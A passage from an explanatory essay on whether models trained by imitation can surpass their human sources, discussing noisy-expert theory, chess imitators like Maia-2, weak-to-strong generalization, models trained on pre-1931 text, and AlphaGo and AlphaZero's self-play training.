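$$(1-\eta)^{-H}$$

This number is one divided by the probability that a demonstration contains no noisy step. For a task of 100 steps, it is 2.7 if the expert goes wrong on 1% of steps, about 170 at 5%, and about 38,000 at 10%. The number stays small as long as a typical demonstration contains no more than about one error, and rises very quickly beyond that.

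Online imitation learning, in which the noisy expert advises the learner during its own attempts, avoids this exponential growth. An expert who makes random mistakes 10% of the time is right 90% of the time in any one situation, so the learner can average out the mistakes at each step before moving on to the next. Sriraman and colleagues give a method in which the number of attempts needed grows with the square of the task's length.

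In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model to add 31 numbers and report the remainder after division by 7, writing out its intermediate steps. They then turned this nearly perfect model into a noisy teacher by giving it a 20% chance of an error at each token and making it write only random tokens after its first error. A student model that copied the teacher's recorded outputs learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. A student that made its own attempts, always choosing its most probable token, and queried the noisy teacher about them reached perfect accuracy. Existing methods that sampled the student's attempts at random also failed.

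A second experiment used school mathematics problems. The teacher, a language model with a billion weights, solved about 60% of them at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 4, its answers were so erratic that it solved none. A smaller model trained from the teacher at this higher temperature, using one version of the new method, still solved some of the problems and so surpassed its teacher. However, the noise was artificial, and the teacher was already known to be competent at the lower temperature.

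Most of the theoretical results assume that the learner knows how often the expert errs and in what way. When the learner doesn't know this, Sriraman and colleagues' guarantee requires that the expert, apart from errors, always choose the same action in a given situation, and that the errors not be concentrated too heavily on any one action. A blunder tempting enough to be made very often would violate the second condition.

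Mistakes do less damage in chess than in the worst case of this theory. After a blunder, both players keep looking for good moves, so the rest of the game still contains useful examples. In a long proof, one false step can make everything after it worthless. Since pretraining on text also uses a fixed record, ChessFormer's success is weak evidence that low temperature alone would remove the errors from long chains of human reasoning.

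### Stronger teachers leave less to remove

If every move is either right or wrong, a model at a temperature of zero is right in exactly those positions where the most common move in its data is the best one. It surpasses the best player only if it is right more often than that player. This is easy when the best player is right 40% of the time and makes varied mistakes. If the best player is right 95% of the time, choosing the most common move can add at most 5 percentage points, and positions where most players make the same mistake could easily cancel that gain. Averaging out mistakes can therefore take a model well past mediocre players, but it can take a model past the best players only if they too make frequent and largely independent errors.

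Current imitators of the best chess players are much weaker than the players themselves. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a transformer, trained only by prediction, that beat the ChessFormer capped at 1500 by 163 games to 7, with 30 draws. Both models always chose their most probable legal move. The developers of CHSM8 expected a large gap because ChessFormer had learned only from weaker players. They also adapted their model to imitate 14 individual players, including the grandmasters Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura. For 13 of the 14, it became better at predicting the player's moves, but its strength hardly changed. The version that imitated So rated about 1910 against Stockfish, on a scale where the strongest humans are near 3000. These models are still too weak for removing a grandmaster's remaining errors to matter.

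In 2025, more than 143,000 players on Chess.com voted on moves against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, and drew, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Carlsen called their play very sound, though perhaps not the most enterprising. The pieces started in a shuffled arrangement, which made memorised openings less useful. But mentors advised the crowd, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, so the votes were not independent. A single draw is also little evidence that such a crowd would match Carlsen over many games.

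Voting is least useful when only a few people see the right answer. If the world champion were among the 10% of players who found the winning rook sacrifice in the earlier example, the others would outvote the champion.

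## Can imitation produce answers that no person in the data could give?

A vote can only return an answer that many people already gave. Cancelling mistakes by voting is one of five ways Cunningham thinks an imitator might surpass people. The others are specialization, interpolation, better priors and tacit knowledge. Cunningham thinks only the last three could take a model past the best person on each question.

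Specialization explains the earlier example of the doctor and the lawyer. It makes a model sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, but also like an astrologer on astrology. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 about people born under Virgo, it listed their supposed traits as if they were facts. Every correct answer a model gets this way still comes from someone who knew it.

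### Filling the gaps between people

Interpolation means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. The following invented figures have the same structure as an algebraic example Cunningham gives. One farmer always irrigates, and gets 10 tonnes per hectare with fertilizer and 7 without. Another always fertilizes, and gets 10 tonnes with irrigation and 6 without. Neither has grown a crop with no irrigation and no fertilizer. A model trained on both farmers' records could work out that fertilizer adds 3 tonnes and irrigation adds 4, so a field with neither should yield 3 tonnes.

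The calculation assumes that the two effects add up. If fertilizer does nothing on dry soil, the untreated field yields 6 tonnes and the model is wrong. The calculation also assumes that the farmers only make claims about what they have seen. If both guess about every kind of field, Cunningham expects the model to learn something like the average of their beliefs, and to do worse than each farmer on the questions that farmer could answer from experience.

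Cunningham could not find a clear-cut question that a language model answers correctly and no human can. The closest real case is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which answered questions fairly well in Catalan although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. It could probably give some answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. But a bilingual person with a library could have done the same, since the model was combining a language and facts that people already knew separately.

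A prior is an assumption that a learner brings to the data, for example that a quantity changes smoothly or in cycles. Learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same data. In Cunningham's example, which is similar to that of Kepler and Brahe's tables, a language model trained on astronomical observations might pick up a cycle that nobody has noticed. It would still answer a direct question about Venus as an astronomer of the time would, but when completing a report of where observers saw Venus, it might make a prediction that follows the cycle. Someone could then map the cycle by collecting many such predictions.

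Research since the 1950s has found that simple regression models beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few pieces of information, so a computer's assumptions can fit the world better than a person's. However, Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model beating people for this reason.

Tacit knowledge lets many people recognise a persuasive slogan even though they can't write one. A model that predicts their judgments has captured some of what they respond to, and a program can then search for the slogan with the highest predicted rating. In one experiment that Cunningham cites, people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to summaries by human writers 70% of the time. The writers may not have been aiming for what the raters valued, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The method also goes beyond imitation, because it favours text that people would rate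 highly, whether or not anyone would have written it.

### Simulated experts with partial knowledge

Abreu and colleagues turned some of these ideas into experiments. They distinguish three ways for an imitator to surpass its sources:

- **Skill denoising:** the model cancels out the experts' independent mistakes, as ChessFormer did.
- **Skill selection:** the experts know different subjects, and the model answers each question like the people who know about it.
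- **Skill generalization:** no expert knows the answer, but the model can work it out from what several of them know.

For skill selection, they proved a condition that any two experts $a$ and $b$ must meet. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be expert $a$'s average reward on question $x$, and let $g(a|x)$ be the probability that $a$ wrote a training answer to that question. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can beat both experts only if

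$$E\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

where $E$ is the average over the test questions. In other words, each expert must tend to write more on the questions where that expert does better. The proof is short. On each question, the model beats $b$ by $g(a|x)$ times $a$'s lead over $b$, and it beats $a$ by $g(b|x)$ times $b$'s lead over $a$. Both amounts must be positive on average, and adding them gives the condition.

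In the earlier example, the doctor leads the lawyer by 60 points on medical questions and writes 90% of the medical text, while the lawyer writes 10%. Multiplying the lead by the difference in their shares gives $60 \times 0.8 = 48$. Legal questions give the same product, so the condition holds. But meeting the condition does not guarantee that the model surpasses the best person. If the doctor scored 90 on everything, the lawyer scored 30, and the doctor wrote 90% of all the text, the product would again be 48, but the model would score 84, which is worse than the doctor.

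To test all three mechanisms, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model invent the names, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each simulated expert held some true and some false beliefs, and wrote paragraphs based on them.

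In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. After training on the writing of 100 such experts, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The experiment confirms the theory in the case most favourable to it, because the researchers made the experts' errors independent.

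In the selection test, each expert knew only certain subjects. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy rose as experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

The generalization test bears most directly on whether a model can go beyond everyone in its data. It used two-step questions, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One expert knew who wrote the film, another knew which award that person had won, and nobody knew both. The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion weights, on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert did know both parts. These two-step facts taught the model the form of such questions.

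| Condition | Accuracy on two-step questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Trained model, answering directly | 34% |
| With more varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate person or thing first | over 60% |

The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, but it usually failed to combine two facts it could state separately. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step training examples, but how much any one expert knows limits that number. Writing out the intermediate step helped because some expert could then answer each step, which, as Abreu and colleagues point out, turns generalization back into selection.

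They also offer a theory of when a model will learn to combine facts. A learner biased towards simple solutions should do so once memorising every two-step answer takes more storage than memorising the single facts plus a rule for chaining them. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 single facts, so unless the rule takes a lot of storage, the theory would predict better results than 34%. Real networks seem less biased towards simple solutions than the theory assumes.

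Chaining two facts is also a modest achievement, since any of the experts could have answered by asking a colleague. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. Still, nobody has time to ask every colleague everything, and a model that has read all of their work might find useful combinations that no group of people would think to look for.

### What a weak player's imitator still encodes

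A model might also be able to do more than its imitation reveals, like the actress in Yudkowsky's comparison. *Playing Dumb* tests a version of this idea on Maia-2, which can be set to imitate chess players in any of 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which the model blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. They could then change the rating while keeping the position and the weights the same.

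Researchers first looked for chess concepts in Maia-2's internal state. For each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the internal state whether the concept is present on the board. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the weakest setting and the strongest. When Maia-2 imitates a beginner who overlooks a threat to the queen, its internal state still contains the information that the queen is under threat.

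A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether this information could improve the model's moves. They retrained only the output layer, which converts the internal state into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the weights, separately for each of 71 concepts. In positions that the layer had not trained on, the share of best moves in the weakest band, below 1200, rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on internal states from the strongest setting, the share in the weakest band still reached 80.0%. Amplifying the internal features linked to a concept, without any retraining, raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

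These results are good evidence that Maia-2 still has the information it needs to play better when it plays badly at low settings. They are not evidence that it could beat the best players in its data, because the target moves were ones it already chose at its highest setting. The retraining therefore brought its imitation of beginners up to the level of its imitation of strong players. A layer retrained for one concept also did worse on average than the original model on positions involving other concepts, in all but the weakest band.

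All 172 concepts can also be read from the current position, but much of the difference between masters and amateurs is in planning several moves ahead. A more relevant experiment would use positions where Maia-2 is wrong at every setting and a chess engine finds the right move. If retraining the output layer helped with new positions of that kind, the network would contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its imitations at any setting.

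### Strong students with weak teachers

Researchers at OpenAI had asked a related question about language models three years earlier. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model to predict those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student closed:

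$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

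The student could beat the teacher model that labelled its examples because it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. Similarly, Maia-2's internal state needed only a new output layer. Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may make the problem look too easy, since GPT-4's pretraining text contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks. There is no reason to think the student also surpassed the people who wrote that text.

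A second warning is that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. GPT-4 may have had no ready way to predict the small model's errors, but human errors are common in the training data, so a model trained on human labels may reproduce them easily. The original Maia's success at predicting terrible blunders suggests that this is a serious concern.

Later work has mostly supported the view that weak labels bring out existing knowledge, and has clarified when they do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. Its explanation is that the two have different knowledge, so the student can add the teacher's to its own. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the process mathematically in small networks, and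 also treats it as a way to draw out knowledge from pretraining.

But the gains are not dependable. The research group EleutherAI tried several methods in a follow-up, and only the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students with weak teachers still trail models trained on correct answers, and the teacher's confident mistakes do much more damage when the test differs from the training examples. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds conditions in a simplified model under which the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels from the teacher falls within a certain range. Above that range, more labels make the student worse.

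### Imagining a wiser person

Sutskever's argument is more ambitious, because it concerns insight that nobody in the data has. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he suggested a model that had learned how people's traits produce their behaviour could combine those traits in new ways and predict what a person with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us" would do. He expected this to work fairly well, but not without limit.

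Some extrapolation beyond the best human examples is plausible. A model that has read essays by weak, average and excellent students has probably learned what improves from one level to the next, and it might continue the trend a little way past the best of them. But training doesn't test this extrapolation. The model's predictions of real students are compared with what those students wrote, and there are no essays by a hypothetical better student to use in the same way. The data does contain a lot of writing about geniuses, much of it fiction by people who were not geniuses, so a model asked for a brilliant answer might produce one that sounds brilliant but isn't.

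Critics of the argument also ask why developers work so hard to collect human text. If predicting any data well enough leads to an understanding of the world, then predicting recordings of weather or radio signals should as well. Developers prefer text because people have already done most of the work of observing the world and describing what matters in it. On this view, a model learns quickly until it reaches the level of human knowledge. It can go further, but only by learning from the world directly, which is much slower and takes more effort for each new piece of knowledge.

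In a 2025 conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He did not withdraw his earlier argument, which depends on models guessing what a wiser person would do. That guess is an extreme case of generalization, so if models generalize poorly, they will probably guess poorly too.

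### Models that stop at a date

The most direct test of whether a model can go beyond its data is to ask it for a discovery made after the data ends. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed what The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

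General relativity suits the test because, unlike quantum mechanics, it needed few new measurements. Physicists in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein worked out most of his theory by thinking about gravity and acceleration. If a model failed the test, missing observations would not explain much of the failure.

Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

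One test measured the probability the model gave to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar fall around the cutoffs of several historical models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. These measurements mainly confirm that the models lack knowledge of later events. They provide little evidence about reasoning, because even the most intelligent person in 1930 could not have deduced who would win an election in 1960.

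In a more direct test, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, these models solved far fewer problems than matching models trained on web text, but larger training runs slowly improved the results. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests the model had some grasp of how to reverse an operation and could apply it to a kind of text that did not exist when its training data ended.

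Levine and colleagues suggest later inventions as harder targets, including a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. A success would need careful checking, because modern text gets into old collections through wrong dates and introductions added later. Their model can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. A failure to discover relativity would also be hard to interpret, because a much stronger model of this kind might still succeed. Their model is small by current standards, and much of its text comes from poor scans. In their experiments, uncorrected machine transcriptions were only 30% as efficient for training as human ones.

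Tests of current models on recent science have a different weakness. *InquiTree* (2026) gave AI agents research tasks based on 30 papers, some published after the models' training data ended. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the later papers. The drop suggests that having read the earlier papers helped, but it doesn't measure how well the models reason about new problems. Some of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so their results are a poor test of what imitation alone can do.

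Even a model able to produce general relativity would probably produce many false theories too. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines a discovery as a true statement missing from the training data. A model can make one only if it gives some probability to statements it has never seen. Statisticians estimate the total probability of unseen statements by the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 150 of 1,000 recorded facts appear only once, the next fact has roughly a 15% chance of being new.

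But most unseen statements are false. The paper proposes that discoveries lie in a narrow band of plausible conjectures, between what the data supports and a much larger mass of nonsense. It also proves that this band does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. A model trained to predict the text of 1911 might rate a wrong theory of gravity as highly as the right one. Astronomers had the same problem with Einstein's theory until 1919, when they photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measured how far the starlight had bent.

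## Did human games help AlphaGo or hold it back?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can test an unfamiliar idea by playing it out and seeing who wins. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind built a series of Go programs. The last, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the earlier versions that had used them.

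Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more modest claim that none of the human data was necessary. DeepMind's results support this claim much better than the claim that human games held AlphaGo back.

### From human moves to Move 37

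A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the first AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which moves to consider and to judge the positions they led to.

The team began with imitation learning. They trained a policy network on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top amateur ranks. On another million positions from these games, held out for testing, the network predicted the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team then improved a copy of the network with RL, having it play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the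 original.

Next, DeepMind trained a value network, which looks at a position and predicts who will win. There were too few human games for this. A network trained on them memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on games it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. Its error was then about 0.23 both on positions it had seen and on new ones.

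Finally, a tree search combined the networks. AlphaGo looks ahead by running many simulations from the current position. At each position $s$ in a simulation, it follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that included that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and the constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that have a high probability and that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a very fast playout to the end of the game. It then updates $Q$ for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays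 the move it tried most often.

AlphaGo played better when its search used the network trained to imitate human games than when it used the network improved by RL, even though the RL network was the stronger player on its own. A search needs several candidate moves to compare, and Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

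Without search, the imitation network had an Elo rating of 1517. Crazy Stone, a program that had reached 6 dan on KGS, was rated 1929, so the network was probably weaker than the weakest players it had learned from. The full AlphaGo system was rated 2890 on one machine and 3140 on many. In October 2015, it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, who was rated 2908. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

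The most famous move of that match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought Move 37 was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

A vote among human players would not have chosen this move, and lowering the imitation network's temperature would have made it even less likely. But a search can still find such a move. With $c = 5$, the value AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.005 after 100 simulations, 0.05 after 10,000 and 0.5 after a million. Eventually the bonus is large enough for the search to try the move. If the positions that follow look good, the move's $Q$ rises and the search returns to it. A system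 that starts by imitating people can therefore find strong moves that people would almost never play.

Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google estimated was equally improbable. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, later said that the policy network had not guided the program to the right reply. In this case, a network trained on human games may have steered the search away from something important.

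### Training a network to match its own search

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It started with random weights and used a single network that gives both move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction of the winner $v$. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training loop with five steps:

1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of the tree search, guided by the current network.
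2. It converts the number of visits to each move into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks a move at random from these probabilities, and after that it plays the most visited move.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search and its predictions come closer to the results of the games.
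5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of training games.

Step 4 lowers this loss:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The result $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, so the first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second term is the same cross-entropy loss as in imitation learning, but with the search's probabilities in place of a human's move. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, which discourages memorising. Its constant $c$ is unrelated to the one in the search formula.

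The second term would have a very different effect in the earlier chess position, where an imitator of human players gave the winning rook sacrifice a probability of only 10%. Suppose a search starts from the imitator's probabilities and visits the capture 200 times, castling 100 times and the sacrifice 1,300 times. These visit counts give probabilities of 12.5%, 6.25% and 81.25%. The network's loss against them is 2.01, and it falls to 0.60 if the network learns to match them exactly. Training with the same loss as before would then raise the sacrifice's probability from 10% to about 81%, because the network would be imitating the search, which is a better player than the humans it imitated earlier.

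Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator, meaning that it takes a policy and usually returns a stronger one. A perfect imitator can do no better on average than its best teacher, but here the teacher is the network plus a search of 1,600 simulations. Once the network has learned to choose the search's moves without searching, the search starts from better guesses and becomes a better teacher. Imitation is still limited within each round, but the limit rises from one round to the next.

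A search guided by a random network starts with no information about good play. The first information comes from finished games. The network can learn from them to evaluate positions near the end, where the winner is easiest to predict. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then reach those late positions and use the evaluations, so the improvement can spread step by step back towards the opening.

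### What the games and ratings show

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. DeepMind entered it in a tournament with AlphaGo Lee; AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten Fan Hui; and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Every program had five seconds per move.

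| Program | Trained on human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3055 |

Without search, the network's rating was 2,130 points lower, but it was still nearly as strong as the full AlphaGo Fan system, which ran on 176 graphics processors. The network had learned to produce immediately much of what earlier programs had to find by searching.

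AlphaGo Zero also played 100 longer games against Master and won 89. The 327-point gap in their ratings predicts almost the same result:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-327/400}} \approx 0.87$$

Chance alone could easily shift the score of such a match by three or four games. The paper prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would predict only 69 wins. This is probably a misprint, because the paper also equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, which matches the formula with 10.

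### Separating human games from everything else

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is poor evidence about the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network design. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design by training four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Switching to the newer type of network added more than 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Lee finished 1,446 points behind the final AlphaGo Zero, so the network design could account for most of that gap.

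The researchers also ran a much fairer comparison. They trained a second network, with the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, on human games from KGS. The loss had the same form, but the network learned to predict the human's move instead of the search's probabilities. They gave less weight to predicting the winner, to stop the network from memorising game results.

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, matching 54.3% of those in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also started out much stronger, since the self-taught player began with random moves. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but the paper's data table shows a larger error for the human-trained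 network (0.207) than for the self-taught one (0.177).

This is good evidence that learning from one's own search can beat imitating a fixed set of human games. It is weak evidence on whether human games are a bad place to start, because the human-trained network was never trained further by self-play. The final AlphaGo Zero matched only 51.3% of the professionals' moves but was far stronger than they were, so predicting their moves better would have been a poor measure of further progress at Go.

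AlphaGo Master is the closest thing to a test of the effect of starting from human games. According to the Methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Master used the same network design, RL algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with imitation of human play. Okun, who reported on AlphaGo's 2017 matches in Wuzhen, China, wrote that Master's networks learned from self-play games by its predecessors, so any remaining human influence came through those games. Master's 60 wins over top professionals show that human games did not limit it to human level.

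AlphaGo Zero was stronger still, but it also differed from Master in other ways. Master kept the rollouts and handcrafted inputs of earlier versions, such as how many stones a move would capture. AlphaGo Zero's only inputs were the stones on the board and their recent history, and it judged positions with its network alone. Its final version trained for 40 days and had twice as many layers as the version trained for three days, but the paper does not give Master's size or training time. DeepMind did not report a comparison in which the only difference was whether a program started from human games or random play.

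It is unclear whether the handcrafted inputs helped or hurt Master. Silver and Hassabis list removing these inputs among the changes that improved AlphaGo Zero. But Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, found that adding some Go-specific inputs significantly improved learning in KataGo, another program that starts from random play.

Starting from human games could plausibly do lasting harm. If people almost never play a move, a network trained on their games gives it a very low probability, so the search rarely tries it and self-play has little chance to correct the mistake. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the probabilities for the first move of every search. Wu found that this was not always enough, because a good move tried due to the noise might get an unfavourable first evaluation and be dropped before further search could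 reveal its value. KataGo therefore gives such moves a minimum number of tries. The same problem can affect habits learned in self-play.

Even if human games caused all of Master's 327-point deficit against AlphaGo Zero, both programs were still superhuman. Human games also gave the human-trained network a head start that AlphaGo Zero took up to a day to overcome. A similar head start would matter much more in a field where practice is slow or expensive.

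### What AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, and what it learned late

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. It also found joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over generations. In some corners it first favoured a common human sequence and later preferred a previously unknown variation.

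The overlap suggests that much of what Go players had learned was true of the game and not just custom, so a player starting without human help would have to rediscover it. People took thousands of years to learn it, but AlphaGo Zero took days, so learning it from people saved little time in Go.

AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders surprisingly late in its training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, and the other keeps extending it, often in a zigzag across the whole board. A stone near the far end can decide whether the group escapes. The original AlphaGo had not needed to learn this, because its inputs already indicated whether a ladder would work.

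Some later self-taught programs never fully mastered ladders. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which copied AlphaZero's method, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). But *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that the program often mishandled ladders. ELF OpenGo was therefore superhuman by Cunningham's strong standard but could still fail the super-strong one, because a beginner who knew about ladders could have found a better move in some positions.

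*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) treats ladders as a problem of following long sequences. A network that mostly combines information from neighbouring points may have trouble relating the start of a ladder to a stone on the other side of the board. A person can be told to look along the diagonal. KataGo's designers gave it an input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, so here human knowledge supplied something that networks tend not to learn from self-play.

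### Chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero might have succeeded because its design suited Go. Its network handles the board as an image, and the program exploited the symmetry of Go's rules, which stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested this possibility with AlphaZero in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero made no use of those symmetries and applied the same algorithm and network design to chess, shogi and Go. Each version started from random play and was given only the rules.

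AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. It first outperformed Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), after two hours. Fully trained, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 50 Elo points, though frequent draws make rating differences in top-level chess look small. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

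AlphaZero also found the common human chess openings by itself and played them often. In shogi, it frequently used one of the two most popular human openings but rarely the other. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program would give up pieces early in a game for an advantage that came much later. Human players have since studied its games, as they did AlphaGo's unusual moves.

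Chess programs that relied on human knowledge had been beating the best humans for about two decades, because they could apply rules for judging positions to millions of positions per second. The 2016 version of Stockfish was a program of this kind, with rules written and tuned by strong players and programmers. AlphaZero beat it while examining about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, which shows that AlphaZero's network, trained through self-play, was a better guide for search than those rules.

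### What Go supplies that most fields lack

AlphaGo Zero's method depends on three features that board games share. The first is exact rules. The program can compute exactly what position will follow each move, so it can search many moves ahead without the errors of an imperfect model. A doctor can't try 1,600 treatments on exact copies of a patient before choosing one. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, David Silver discussed how later versions of the algorithm learned to play without being given the rules. A program that learns its own model of a game still needs real games and their results to learn from.

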